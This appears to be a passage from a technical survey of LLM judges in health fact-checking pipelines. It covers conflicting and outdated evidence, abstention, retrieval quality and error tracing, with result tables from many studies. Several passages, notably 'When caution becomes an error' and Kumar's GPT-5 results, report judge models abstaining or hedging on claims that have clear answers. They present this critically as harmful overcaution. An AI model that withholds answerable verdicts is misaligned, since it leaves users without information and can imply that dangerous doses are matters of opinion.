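Han and colleagues also tried to catch confident mistakes with a second program. They trained a simple classifier to estimate *r*, the probability that an answer is wrong despite a confidence above 70%. The classifier used the judge's confidence and embeddings of the question and pages. Their conflict-aware score combines *r* with the judge's confidence, *c*:

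score = (1 − α) × c − α × r

The team set α, which controls the classifier's weight, to 0.5. Suppose one verdict has a confidence of 0.95 and a risk of 0.70, and another has a confidence of 0.80 and a risk of 0.10. The first scores 0.125 and the second 0.35, so the pipeline ranks the second higher, although the judge's confidence in it was lower. The pipeline answers the highest-scoring items and abstains on the rest.

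The table shows how many percentage points the score added to accuracy on the answered items, compared with abstaining by confidence alone.

| Target share of items answered | Incorrect page only | Both pages, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 20.4 | 10.4 |
| 25% | 33.4 | 14.4 |

The gain in the middle column is large partly because the alternative, abstaining based on confidence, did poorly. With only an incorrect page, it was slightly worse than answering everything.

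A working pipeline would probably gain less, because the team trained a separate classifier for each condition and a working pipeline doesn't know in advance whether its packet is wrong. The 920 items also cover only 81 questions. If the team split the items at random, most questions would appear in both the training and test sets, and the classifier could learn which questions a model gets wrong without learning to recognise conflict.

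### When sound studies disagree

In HealthContradict, one page is always wrong, but research papers can also reach opposite conclusions because they studied different patients or used different methods. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in November 2026 on 3,602 questions, each with two to four PubMed abstracts. They divided the questions into four groups, including apparent and substantive conflicts. In an apparent conflict, the study conditions explain the difference, such as one experiment using muscle cells and another using white blood cells. In a substantive conflict, the studies address much the same question and nothing in the abstracts explains why they disagree.

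The models first had to name the group. In a separate test, the researchers told them the group and how to handle it, then compared their answers with a reference conclusion that two reviewers had confirmed.

| Group | Questions | Group correctly named, average | Answers matching the reference, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible findings | 1,440 | 80.5% | 84–96% |
| Apparent conflict | 901 | 47.8% | 72–93% |
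| Substantive conflict | 780 | 50.6% | 4–34% |
| Insufficient evidence | 481 | 76.7% | 53–100% |

On substantive conflicts, Gemini 3.6 Flash did best with 34%, followed by GPT-6.1 Terra with 19%. An automated review of the 5,376 failures found that the model had not committed to a main conclusion in 69% of them and had misread the evidence in only 1.5%.

The scoring rules partly explain the low scores. Answers had to choose one side, and an abstention counted as a failure even if it was scientifically defensible. Some of the reference conclusions are also questionable. One linked a gene variant to a higher risk of colorectal cancer. Gemini concluded from a meta-analysis in the packet that the risk was lower, and its answer was marked as a failure. The software that proposed the reference conclusions initially gave original studies slightly more weight than reviews, the reverse of the usual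 ranking in medicine. The two leading models also ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning.

A health checker with a "conflicting evidence" label could count many of these refusals as correct verdicts. The models' failure to recognise half of the substantive conflicts is more worrying for such a checker. They labelled 35% of these conflicts as apparent, which means they explained the disagreement in a way the reviewers did not accept.

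Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, found almost the opposite fault. They gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked 284 questions about the results, such as whether a treatment led to more strokes, fewer or the same number. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched Cochrane on 62% of the questions. The models did worst when Cochrane's conclusion was "uncertain effect", which was one of the options, and often chose a definite answer instead. Prompting the models to grade the evidence did not fix their lack of scepticism.

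The two findings are compatible. Zhang, Ma and colleagues asked for written answers, in which a model can list both sides, and did not count uncertainty as a correct response to a substantive conflict. Polzak and colleagues asked for one label from a list, and uncertainty was sometimes the correct label. A fact-checking verdict is also a label, so a judge that hedges in its explanations may still give verdicts that are too definite.

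Polzak and colleagues also report that DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions when every study, read alone, supported Cochrane's conclusion, and on 41% when none did. This gap is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 itself decided what each study supported. If it misread a study alone, it would probably misread it in the packet too. But reviewers often reach a conclusion that no single study supports, for instance by pooling small trials or finding that all of them are badly designed, and a judge that only looks for the majority view would miss it.

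### Outdated evidence

A search of medical literature returns old papers along with new ones. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects answers about medicines. They took patient leaflets for 1,476 medicines from Australia's regulator and turned the six standard headings into questions, such as how to use the medicine and whether it has side effects. Five open models answered each question using up to five PubMed abstracts from 1975 to 2025. The team measured how closely the answers resembled the leaflets.

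Word overlap with the leaflets fell by about 12% on average when the packet held the abstracts that contradicted others most instead of those ranked most relevant. The paper reports a drop of 18.2%, which doesn't match its own table. Using the least contradictory abstracts produced a drop about three-quarters as large, so most of the drop probably came from using less relevant texts.

The study provides little evidence about outdated research because it didn't compare answers based on old abstracts with answers based on new ones. Word overlap is also a poor measure of medical accuracy, because statements with opposite meanings, such as "take with food" and "do not take with food", can share most of their words.

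In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (October 2026), Zeng, Zhan and colleagues tested the effect of changing guidance more directly, using 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. Each of 14 models received the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. GPT-5 then graded whether the model's answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included every relevant part of the new advice.

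| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Even the small model, Qwen, kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers, and an instruction to prioritize the new evidence reduced this to 4.3%. The instruction barely changed how often Qwen fully applied the revision (59.3%). The models more often left out part of the new advice, such as a condition on who should receive a treatment. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen's answers and found 144 incomplete, including 61 that were clinically wrong.

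Outdated content survived most often when a guideline had changed the strength or certainty of its advice, for example from "recommended" to "may be considered". The verdict on many health claims depends on that difference. The prompt in this test identified the older recommendation, but a web packet may not. A pipeline should therefore put a date on every passage and, where possible, note which document replaced which.

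### When the evidence contradicts model memory

When a model's own knowledge conflicts with a retrieved article, the model's knowledge may be what is out of date. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected 512 questions on which the conclusions of systematic reviews had changed, and found that all eight models tested relied on outdated knowledge. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on what guidelines recommended in earlier years as on current guidelines. A model's memory is therefore a poor guide to whether a claim was correct when someone posted it.

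These results favour trusting the retrieved evidence, but *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) shows the danger of trusting it completely. The researchers replaced the real treatment in 203 of Polzak and colleagues' questions, and in the trial reports, with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a SIM card, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. Nine models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, then answered the altered questions.

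Without the trial reports, the models answered "uncertain" more often. When given the reports, they mostly drew the same conclusions about the substitutes as about the real treatments. Even when the prompt urged scepticism, each model's share of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 percentage points higher for the substitutes than for the originals. In one answer, the model tried to make sense of the SIM card by suggesting it might be a flat, possibly absorbable material.

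Whether this behaviour is a fault depends on the judge's task. The questions asked what the supplied studies showed, so a model that summarises them is following instructions. That is probably the right response to an invented word, because the name of a new drug would look just as unfamiliar. But any doctor would doubt a report that mustard gas helps patients. A health checker meant to tell people what is true, and not just what the supplied studies reported, needs some way to flag such reports as suspect.

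Mo and colleagues tried two defenses. In the first, another model flagged implausible or dangerous evidence before it was passed to the judge model. In the second, the judge model first answered without the evidence, then received its own answer alongside the evidence. Both defenses slightly increased uncertainty in two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the models' answers still tended to follow the evidence.

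Making a judge trust the retrieved articles more or less may only replace one kind of error with another. In Zhang, Bornet and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 58.7% of its correct answers when it saw an incorrect page and kept 66.5% of its wrong answers when it saw a correct one. Meditron3 8B, the medical version, did better on both measures, at 31.9% and 38.3%, so a judge can learn to use good evidence more without becoming easier to mislead.

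### Four remedies and two pairs of vitamin D studies

When articles conflict, weighing them by quality is better than counting how many are on each side, because a count would favor nine shop pages over one systematic review. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a system in which a language model scores how well an abstract reports its findings, and a program multiplies that score by a weight for the type of study. A meta-analysis has a weight of 1.00 and an expert opinion 0.25. An opinion piece that scores 0.90 therefore ends up with 0.225, while a meta-analysis that scores 0.60 stays at 0.60.

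Some evidence suggests that weighing sources by quality helps. In *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026), ranking sources by quality reduced omissions from 8.3% to 5.0%. Adding reliability grades to the prompt reduced conflicts from 4.7% to 2.7%, but with 301 cases that drop could be due to chance. Leaving the weighing to the judge model seems less effective. When Zhang, Ma and colleagues explicitly allowed Qwen3.6-35B to compare the strength of the studies, it matched the reference on nine of 100 substantive conflicts, up from six.

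A second remedy is to shuffle the evidence, run the judge again and keep only the verdicts that stay the same. None of these studies tested this, but Han and colleagues' averages allow an estimate of its effect. Their models gave the same answer in both orders on 81% of items, and about 83% of those answers were right, compared with 77% for a single random order. Shuffling removes errors caused by position, but it would not catch the errors on about 14% of all items, where the models gave the same wrong answer both times.

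The other two remedies are to answer "conflicting evidence" or to abstain. The table compares all the remedies on two pairs of studies. The first pair is hypothetical and consists of an observational study that links vitamin D to fewer deaths from COVID-19 and a large randomised trial that finds no effect on deaths. The second pair is real. The Spanish trial of a compound related to vitamin D found fewer intensive care admissions, while the Brazilian trial of vitamin D found no significant effect on hospital stays.

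| Remedy | Observational study and large trial | Spanish and Brazilian trials |
|---|---|---|
| Count the articles | Tie | Tie |
| Weigh by study type | Follows the trial | Tie, because both are randomised trials |
| Shuffle the order | Shows whether the verdict depends on position, but not which study is better | The same |
| Answer "conflicting evidence" | Overstates the disagreement, because the trial is much stronger | Misleading, because the trials tested different treatments and outcomes |
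| Abstain | Safe, but ignores a useful trial | Reasonable for the general claim, if the explanation gives both results |

No remedy handles the second pair well on its own, because the two trials only appear to conflict. The pipeline first has to compare their patients, doses and outcomes, as it did when selecting articles. It can then weigh the studies that address the same question, and use the "conflicting evidence" label only if good studies still disagree. Shuffling can help check the judge at the end.

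### When caution becomes an error

Abstaining whenever pages disagree avoids false statements but leaves answerable questions unanswered. Every mixed packet in HealthContradict contains two pages that disagree, so a judge that followed this rule would answer "conflicting evidence" 920 times, even though science supports a definite answer to every question. The same judge would be useless on the web, where almost any medical fact has a page that denies it.

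Excessive caution can also hurt people. Suppose a checker is given the claim that 8 grams of paracetamol a day is safe, and it retrieves official dosing advice and a blog post that dismisses that advice. If it answers "conflicting evidence", a reader may conclude that the safe dose is a matter of opinion. The checker should answer "refuted" despite the blog post.

A simple rule for balancing the two errors is to compare how much harm each does. If a wrong verdict does five times as much harm as an abstention, the judge should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. Abstaining on a dangerous claim does more harm, so the threshold should be lower. But the rule depends on calibrated confidence, and Han and colleagues' models were about 88% confident when the only page was wrong, so they would have passed the 80% threshold on many of those items.

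Ordering the judge to choose a side also has drawbacks. When Zhang, Ma and colleagues told their models that a conflict was substantive and that they had to choose a side, the share of answers that made a properly justified choice rose from 6% to 17%. But the share that stayed within the evidence fell from 75% to 71%, and the share that was internally consistent fell from 67% to 61%. Some models invented reasons for their choice or reversed it when they listed the limitations.

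An accuracy figure may not show that a judge abstains too often. On HealthFC, a judge that always abstained would score 56%. Developers should therefore report how often the judge abstains on claims that have a clear answer separately from how often it abstains on claims that experts could not settle.

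## Reaching a verdict, and the errors judges make

Once the evidence packet is ready, the judge compares it with the claim and returns a verdict. Anyone who wants to check that verdict needs more than a label. For the vitamin D claim, a useful answer might look like this:

| Output | Example |
|---|---|
| Label | Not enough evidence |
| Cited passages | The 2024 review's result on deaths in randomised trials, quoted word for word |
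| Confidence | 75% |
| Reasons | The trials leave the effect on deaths unclear, and no passage concerns a fever at home |

Some developers, such as Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), require more from a judge. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, they had each judge assess every passage in order, quote it exactly and list the passages it had used and ignored. A program then rejected any answer with a missing field or a quotation that was not in the packet. GPT-5.5 passed this check in all 550 attempts and Llama 3.1 8B in 395. Such rejections can themselves change a judge's score.

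Even a genuine quotation may not support the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested models that backed their clinical claims with verbatim quotations. Depending on the model, the quotations fully supported 33.8% to 79.0% of the claims they accompanied. Typical faults were turning "should" into "must" and applying advice for people with diabetes to all patients.

### Six steps and an error at each

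*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, Johns Hopkins University, 2026) divides the judge's work into six steps. Claude Opus 4.7 looked for errors in 281 written explanations from each of six judges. For each step, the table gives a hypothetical error and the share of explanations with an error at that step, from the best judge to the worst.

| Step | Hypothetical error | Explanations with an error |
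|---|---|---|
| Select the relevant passages | The judge cites a small trial in which vitamin D helped and ignores a review that found no clear benefit | 4–22% |
| Read them correctly | A passage says vitamin D "did not significantly reduce" deaths, and the judge reports a reduction | 1–16% |
| Draw a sound inference | The claim is that paracetamol lowers fever, and the judge answers "refuted" because the passage mentions only pain | 8–26% |
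| Match confidence to the evidence | A trial with 20 patients suggests that ginger may ease nausea, and the judge calls this proven | 5–18% |
| Conclude consistently | The judge writes that no passage addresses the claim, then answers "supported" | 0–2% |
| Use nothing outside the packet | The packet gives no dose, and the judge adds a safe daily limit from memory | 0–3% |

The low figure for the last step may be too favourable, because a judge can answer from memory and then cite passages that fit, making its explanation look grounded in the evidence.

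The problem is easier to see when the model gets no evidence. Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, gave GPT-4o only the claim that statins increase blood cholesterol, and it answered "refuted". Statins lower cholesterol, so the claim is false, but the reference label was "not enough evidence". Many users would prefer GPT-4o's answer, though a fact-checker that promises to show its sources would have none to support it.

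### Judging how much the evidence proves

A passage can be relevant and accurate but too weak to support the claim. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) describes a test with 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, but one goes further than the passage, for example by widening its scope or adding a more precise number. A good judge should give the more careful claim a higher score. With an ordinary prompt that asked about support, four model judges failed to do so for 47.2% of the pairs. A prompt that explicitly mentioned the strength of the evidence cut this to 24.5%, so that wording is worth adding, but the judges still miss many exaggerations.

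Judges can also count one study twice. Researchers often publish several papers about a single trial, and a second paper on the same patients is not independent confirmation. Krishna and colleagues tested this with claims such as "erenumab reduces migraine frequency". They started with a packet containing the main report of one erenumab trial, then added either a later analysis of that trial or the report of a different trial.

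When asked which addition came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 answered correctly every time for all three claims in the original test. But when it had to weigh the evidence, it counted the later analysis as independent confirmation in all 15 attempts. It did not make this mistake when the added text was an exact copy.

On two further claims, GPT-5.5 double-counted in four of five attempts at each. The error disappeared when Krishna and colleagues supplied trial identifiers and told the model to group papers by trial. The same instruction did not help Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. The study covers only 14 hand-picked claims, so it can't show how common the error is. Still, a pipeline can avoid much of the double-counting by using trial registration numbers to group papers before passing them to the judge.

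GPT-5.5 did better with other kinds of evidence. It ignored a positive trial that concerned the wrong patients. In another case, the packet linked vitamin D plus calcium to fewer falls in older adults, and the researchers added a trial in which a large annual dose led to more falls. GPT-5.5 correctly reported a conflict.

### The Johns Hopkins test

Huang, Dai and colleagues' main question was whether a pipeline can find the errors that clinicians find in long medical answers. They used MedExpert, a dataset of 540 chatbot answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, in which clinicians had marked false statements. The test worked as follows:

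1. MedScore, the claim splitter described earlier, divided the answers into 27,751 claims.
2. A retriever used each claim as a query and returned ten passages from a collection of 30.3 million, taken from PubMed, medical textbooks and StatPearls, a medical reference work.
3. A judge labelled the claim supported, refuted, no evidence or ambiguous (conflicting evidence).
4. If the judge refuted any claim in a sentence, the program flagged the whole sentence.

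With the best retriever and GPT-5.4 as the judge, the pipeline found 17.0% of the sentences that clinicians had marked, with an F1 of 8.4 out of 100. These figures imply a precision of about 5.6%, so clinicians had marked only about one in 18 of the sentences the pipeline flagged. High precision is difficult here because errors were rare, at 224 in roughly 10,000 sentences.

The team therefore built a more balanced subset. Five clinicians reviewed the 225 sentences originally marked as false, agreed that 86 were false and reclassified the other 139 as correct. The table shows the results on this subset. Recall is the share of the 86 false sentences that the pipeline found, and the last column gives the share of explanations with no error at any of the six steps.

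| Judge | Recall | F1 | Reasoning fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.6% | 35.2 | 89% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22.1% | 32.8 | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 19.8% | 29.6 | 75% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical training) | 16.3% | 25.2 | 71% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8.1% | 14.1 | 67% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 34.9% | 42.6 | 64% |

All these F1 scores are poor. A program that flagged every sentence in the subset would score 55.

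GPT-5.4's recall was 25.6% at both its lowest and highest reasoning settings, although the highest used eight times as many reasoning tokens (units of text). Recall was lower with live search than with the fixed collection, falling from 25.6% to 17.4% with Google and to 15.1% with Google Scholar, whether alone or combined with Google. But in the paper's example of a Google packet, the judge received only short snippets, some cut off mid-sentence, so the comparison is weak evidence about pipelines that open the pages they find.

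In that example, a chatbot had written that dizziness on standing is also known as orthostatic hypotension. A clinician objected that the term is a specific diagnosis. With the medical collection, GPT-5.4 found the term defined as a measured drop in blood pressure and refuted the claim. With Google, it found a UCLA Health page that used the two terms as equivalents and labeled the claim "supported". The site is reputable, but it had simplified the term for patients, and the judge took its wording literally.

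### Few passages were fit for use

The team also compared four retrievers and had Claude Opus 4.7 grade 200 passages from each. A passage counted as usable only if it named the same drug, condition or procedure as the claim, concerned the same patients and circumstances, came from a reliable source, affirmed or contradicted the claim, and was intact. The best retriever was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, with 14.5% of its passages usable, compared with 2% for MedCPT, a widely used retriever trained on PubMed searches.

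Matching the claim's patients and circumstances was the hardest requirement. Only 27% of the Qwen retriever's passages matched them exactly, and 42% took a clear position on the claim. For the claim that a doctor may recommend temporarily lowering a Prozac dose, one retrieved passage discussed raising antidepressant doses in general.

The 14.5% figure is less bad than it sounds because each claim came with ten passages. On average, one or two passages per packet were fully suitable, and one can be enough. But many packets may have had none.

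Better retrieval mostly led to more "supported" verdicts. Replacing MedCPT with the Qwen retriever cut GPT-5.4's share of "no evidence" verdicts from 26% to 8%, while "supported" rose from 65% to 78% and "refuted" only from 5% to 7%. One likely reason is that medical texts usually state what is true and seldom deny the specific mistakes a chatbot might make. Recall ranged from 18.6% to 25.6% across the four retrievers, but these differences could be due to chance.

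### Why the judge with the best recall reasoned worst

Mistral Small 3, a model from January 2025, found 30 of the 86 errors, while GPT-5.4 found 22. But a third of Mistral's explanations were faulty, and Huang, Dai and colleagues call its result mostly lucky guessing.

Judging by the precision figures, much of Mistral's higher recall was luck that came from flagging more sentences. It flagged 55 of the 225 sentences, while GPT-5.4 flagged 39. That gave Mistral eight more correct flags and eight more false alarms. Since 38% of the sentences contained an error, flagging 16 more at random would have found about six errors.

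This habit can raise a judge's score. A sentence in the subset contained three claims on average, and refuting any one of them flagged the whole sentence. A judge that treats a passage saying something different as a contradiction will therefore sometimes get credit for flagging a sentence that is wrong for another reason. Bad inferences can also reduce recall. Gemma 3 made the most unjustified inferences of the six judges but found the fewest errors, presumably because it more often read too much into the evidence to approve a claim.

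The reasoning score measures how well a judge used its packet, while recall measures whether it agreed with the clinicians. If the packet lacks the fact that shows a sentence is wrong, a judge can reason correctly from it and still miss the error.

Mistral Small 3 may not be better than GPT-5.4 at finding errors, because the 95% confidence intervals for their recall overlap (26% to 45% for Mistral and 18% to 36% for GPT-5.4). The other five judges rank in the same order on recall and reasoning. The study is therefore weak evidence that judges with better results can reason worse, but it shows why developers should look at false alarms and explanations before choosing the judge with the highest recall.

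### What counts as an error when the evidence is missing

The clinicians marked each statement as true or false, while the judge had four labels. To compare the two sets of labels, the team had to decide which of the judge's labels counted as finding an error. They tried three mappings, all with GPT-5.4 and the Qwen retriever. The table shows the F1 scores on MedExpert and two sets of ready-made claims, SciFact-Open (a version of SciFact with more abstracts) and CovidFact (claims about COVID-19).

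| Labels counted as an error | MedExpert, full | MedExpert, balanced subset | SciFact-Open | CovidFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 8.4 | 35.2 | 72.5 | 49.7 |
| Refuted or no evidence | 5.9 | 44.2 | 64.4 | 74.6 |
| Refuted, no evidence or ambiguous | 5.7 | 51.1 | 64.0 | 78.2 |

The judge's answers are the same in every row. Counting more labels as errors always raises recall, which goes from 25.6% to 55.8% on the balanced subset. The effect on F1 depends on how many false alarms this adds. In the full set, almost every sentence is correct, so the extra flags are mostly false alarms. In SciFact-Open, about a quarter of the claims have "not enough evidence" as their reference label, and the broader mappings count the judge's correct answers on these claims as false alarms. CovidFact has no such label, and 68% of its claims are false, so treating missing evidence as an error often happens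 to be right, and even calling every claim false would give an F1 of 81.

The narrow mapping is the only honest one to show readers, because a lack of evidence does not make a claim false. The broad mapping may still be more useful in a tool that chooses sentences for a doctor to review.

Judges also confuse refuted claims with claims that the evidence doesn't address. *LLMpedia* (2026), which is not about health, describes a prompt that allows "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. Without this rule, according to the paper, a judge treats missing evidence as contradiction and overcounts false claims. The same rule would suit a health checker.

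The opposite error also occurs. Kumar tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on SciFact and HealthVer. The model correctly identified 95.5% of the SciFact claims that lacked enough evidence, but only 8.8% of the HealthVer claims that were supported. Kumar suspects that the model's training made it too cautious. The minimal reasoning setting may also be a cause, but Kumar did not test a higher one.

SciFact can also make a judge seem better at abstaining than it is. In the version Kumar used, the packet was empty for every claim labelled "not enough evidence" and for no others, so a program could identify that label just by checking whether the packet was empty. Four models trained on this data scored a perfect F1 of 100 on the label in SciFact, but between 0.3 and 27.5 in HealthVer, where the packets contain relevant but inconclusive text.

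Some errors come from the program around the model. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested a small model of an older type that rates each sentence as supporting, contradicting or neutral. The program then compared only the support and contradiction scores. For one claim, 97% of the weight was neutral, but the remaining 3% leaned slightly towards support, so the verdict was "supported". This rule mislabelled 978 of the 1,025 claims that should have received "not enough evidence". On the same clinical claims, three language models that chose the label directly were 79% to 84% accurate, compared with 27% for the older model with this rule.

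### Are the limits fundamental?

Huang, Dai and colleagues conclude that retrieving evidence and then judging it has fundamental limits. Larger models, more reasoning, wider searches and medical training all failed to solve the problem. The consistency of these failures is a good argument for their conclusion. There may be some errors that no search could fix, because a clinician can object to a sentence based on experience that nobody has written down.

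However, the data are too narrow for such a general conclusion. MedExpert covers 108 questions in two specialties, and the main comparisons rest on 86 errors. With so few errors, an improvement of several percentage points could easily fail to reach statistical significance, so a non-significant result does not show that a change has no effect.

The reference labels are also uncertain. Clinicians overturned 139 of the 225 original labels, including 37 that they reclassified as omissions or replaced with an omission. The score of 8.4 on the full set counts every overturned label as an error the pipeline should have found. The clinicians also saw the six judges' votes and explanations, which may have influenced them in the judges' favour.

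*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) found that clinicians miss errors too. Human annotators and GPT-5 checked the same 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections, with GPT-5 working without retrieved evidence. GPT-5's precision was 2% when measured only against labels on which all the first human annotators agreed. After medical experts reviewed the disputed passages, the same GPT-5 output had a precision of 90%.

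The 90% figure is probably somewhat high, because the experts read GPT-5's comments before making their final decision. GPT-5's precision was still 81% to 83% in new runs, whose additional flags nobody reviewed.

Cecil and Freedman then applied the method to MedExpert. Experts confirmed the error in 51 of 65 sections where GPT-5 had found one that MedExpert did not mark. This suggests that many of the apparent false alarms behind the 8.4 were real mistakes. However, the definition of error was broader than MedExpert's, so the result is not a direct audit of MedExpert's labels.

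The figures on reasoning depend on labels from another model, Claude Opus 4.7. Its labels for the retrieved passages agreed closely with people's, with a kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Agreement was weaker on the judges' explanations, where kappa was 0.57 overall and only 0.26 for whether the judge had selected the right passages. Mistral Small 3 had the highest error rate of the six judges at selecting passages, so its score of 64% is particularly uncertain.

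Finally, the study tested simple pipelines with models that are no longer the newest. The pipelines used each claim verbatim as the search query, and the judges could not search again. The strongest judge was GPT-5.4, but by November 2026 researchers were testing GPT-6.1 Terra. Even within the study, the share of fully correct explanations rose from 64% for the oldest judge to 89% for GPT-5.4, and the best retriever found seven times as many suitable passages as MedCPT. The results are good evidence that replacing one part of a simple pipeline does not fix it, but they do not show that better models with better searches would fail in the same way.

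### Strict and lenient judges

Two judges can read the same evidence correctly and still disagree, because one requires the claim to match the evidence more closely. Suppose a video says that melatonin may help some people fall asleep, and a chatbot cites it for the claim that melatonin improves sleep. A lenient judge will accept the claim as a fair summary, while a strict one will call it overstated.

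For *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) collected 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video, 7,084 of them medical. Three judges compared each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. The judges found that between 3.7% and 18.7% of the claims lacked support, depending on the judge and the subject.

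| Judge | Unsupported claims, by subject | Most common complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.7–6.5% | A detail that the video does not mention |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8–6.0% | A detail that the video does not mention |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2–18.7% | An overstated claim |

The two ends of the overall range come from different subjects: Grok's 3.7% is for medical claims, and GPT-5.2's 18.7% is for general knowledge. The other two judges' figures for the same general knowledge claims were 6.0% and 6.5%, so GPT-5.2 reported about three times as many problems. In medicine, overstatement made up 66% of the problems GPT-5.2 reported and about a tenth of those the others reported. Direct contradictions were a small minority of the problems reported by every judge.

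Human annotators did not settle which judge was right. One annotator accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 had rejected, while another, who checked different claims, agreed with GPT-5.2 94% of the time. Grok was the most lenient judge and failed to flag 21 claims that the annotators considered unsupported. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the annotators most often, but the researchers had used its verdicts to balance the samples, which may have raised its agreement rate.

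An unsupported claim is not necessarily false, and some of these claims had support that was missing from the transcript. When Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello let Gemini 3 Flash watch the videos for a balanced sample of about 1,000 claims, the supported share rose from 50% to 63%. That is equivalent to about a quarter of the unsupported claims gaining support, for instance from an on-screen graphic.

For health claims, a strict judge is usually the better choice, because the difference between "may help" and "helps" can affect a treatment decision. But a strict judge produces more objections for people to review. Developers should define overstatement in the prompt, with examples. They should also use the same judge when comparing two pipelines, because a change of judge could look like a threefold change in quality.

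### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge and a clinician can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues studied this in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), using verdicts on completeness rather than truth. An answer is incomplete if it leaves out something a patient needs to know to stay safe, even if every sentence is correct.

They tested Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM 70B and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 mini as judges on MedExpert and on 1,281 conversations from HealthBench, a larger set of health questions with criteria written by clinicians. The judges could barely tell complete answers from incomplete ones. Their AUC, the probability of correctly ranking a complete answer against an incomplete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90%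 of the incomplete ones.

When a model judge and the clinicians both rated an answer incomplete, they identified the same omission in only 24.6% of cases. Their reasons partly overlapped in 45.2% and were entirely different in 30.2%. One pregnant woman had asked about lifting weights. The clinician wanted the answer to warn her about weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the model flagged the lack of a list of symptoms and conditions that should make her stop. Both points seem reasonable, so the model's reason isn't always wrong when it differs from the clinician's. But a program that rewrote the answer using the model's advice would still leave out the clinician's warning.

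These percentages are approximate because GPT-5 mini compared the reasons, guided by a few human-labelled examples. They also don't apply directly to factual errors, where a judge and a clinician can at least point to the same false statement. Under Huang, Dai and colleagues' broadest mapping, GPT-5.4 flagged 48 of the 86 sentences with errors, and its reasons matched the clinicians' in 38 of those 48. That is far better than the result for omissions, though the clinicians had seen the judges' explanations before deciding.

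## Finding out which stage caused an error

If a pipeline answers "supported" to the claim that vitamin D treats COVID-19, the cause could be a badly extracted claim, a poor query, a review the search missed, a one-sided set of evidence or a misread passage. Each fault needs a different fix, and a developer who sees only the final label may add more searches when the judge is ignoring good evidence. To find the cause, the developer can save every stage's output, trace the reference evidence through those outputs, then rerun the judge with different evidence.

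### Saving the outputs and tracing the evidence

The saved record should contain the extracted claim, the queries, the ranked results, the packet exactly as the judge received it, the judge's full reply and the final verdict. It should also include the date and the model version, because web results and models change. Deka and Singh saved one set of PubMed results for each test claim and gave the same abstracts to every model, so differences between models could not come from the search.

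The next step is to check each stage's output, in order, for the reference evidence. The first stage whose output lacks it probably caused the error.

| Last place the reference evidence appears | Likely fault | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | The collection lacks it | Add sources |
| The collection | Query or search | Rewrite the query or change the search method |
| The search results | Article selection | Change the reranker or pass on more texts |
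| The evidence packet | The judge, or the program that processes its reply | Change the prompt, the model or the program |

Suppose the reference evidence for the vitamin D claim is the 2024 review's trial result on deaths. The search ranked the review fourth, but the packet contains only its paragraph on observational studies. The pipeline found the right article but selected the wrong passage, so more searching would not help.

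Some test sets name a long document as the reference evidence without marking the relevant part. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a way to find that part. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini the question, the correct answer and all the chunks of the document, and had it list the chunks needed for the answer. They did this ten times and kept the chunks that were listed more than eight times.

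When the evidence is missing from the search results, the fault may lie in the query rather than the search engine. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) distinguishes the two with a fixed order of checks. It first checks whether the answer was badly formatted, then whether the evidence was sufficient. If the evidence was sufficient, the error lies in the reasoning. If it wasn't, a model checks whether the query sought the right information. The method attributes the error to the retriever if the query was sensible but found nothing useful, and to the component that wrote the query if the query was vague or contained an invented fact.

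Missing reference evidence does not prove that the search failed, because a text the annotators never saw may settle the claim just as well as theirs. Tracing also misses extraction errors, because most test sets supply ready-made claims. To catch these errors, the developer has to compare the extracted claim with the original post before tracing.

### Rerunning the judge with different evidence

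The judge should then check the same claim three times: with no evidence, with the retrieved packet and with the reference evidence.

| No evidence | Retrieved evidence | Reference evidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The search or selection did not supply what the judge needed |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The retrieved texts misled the judge |
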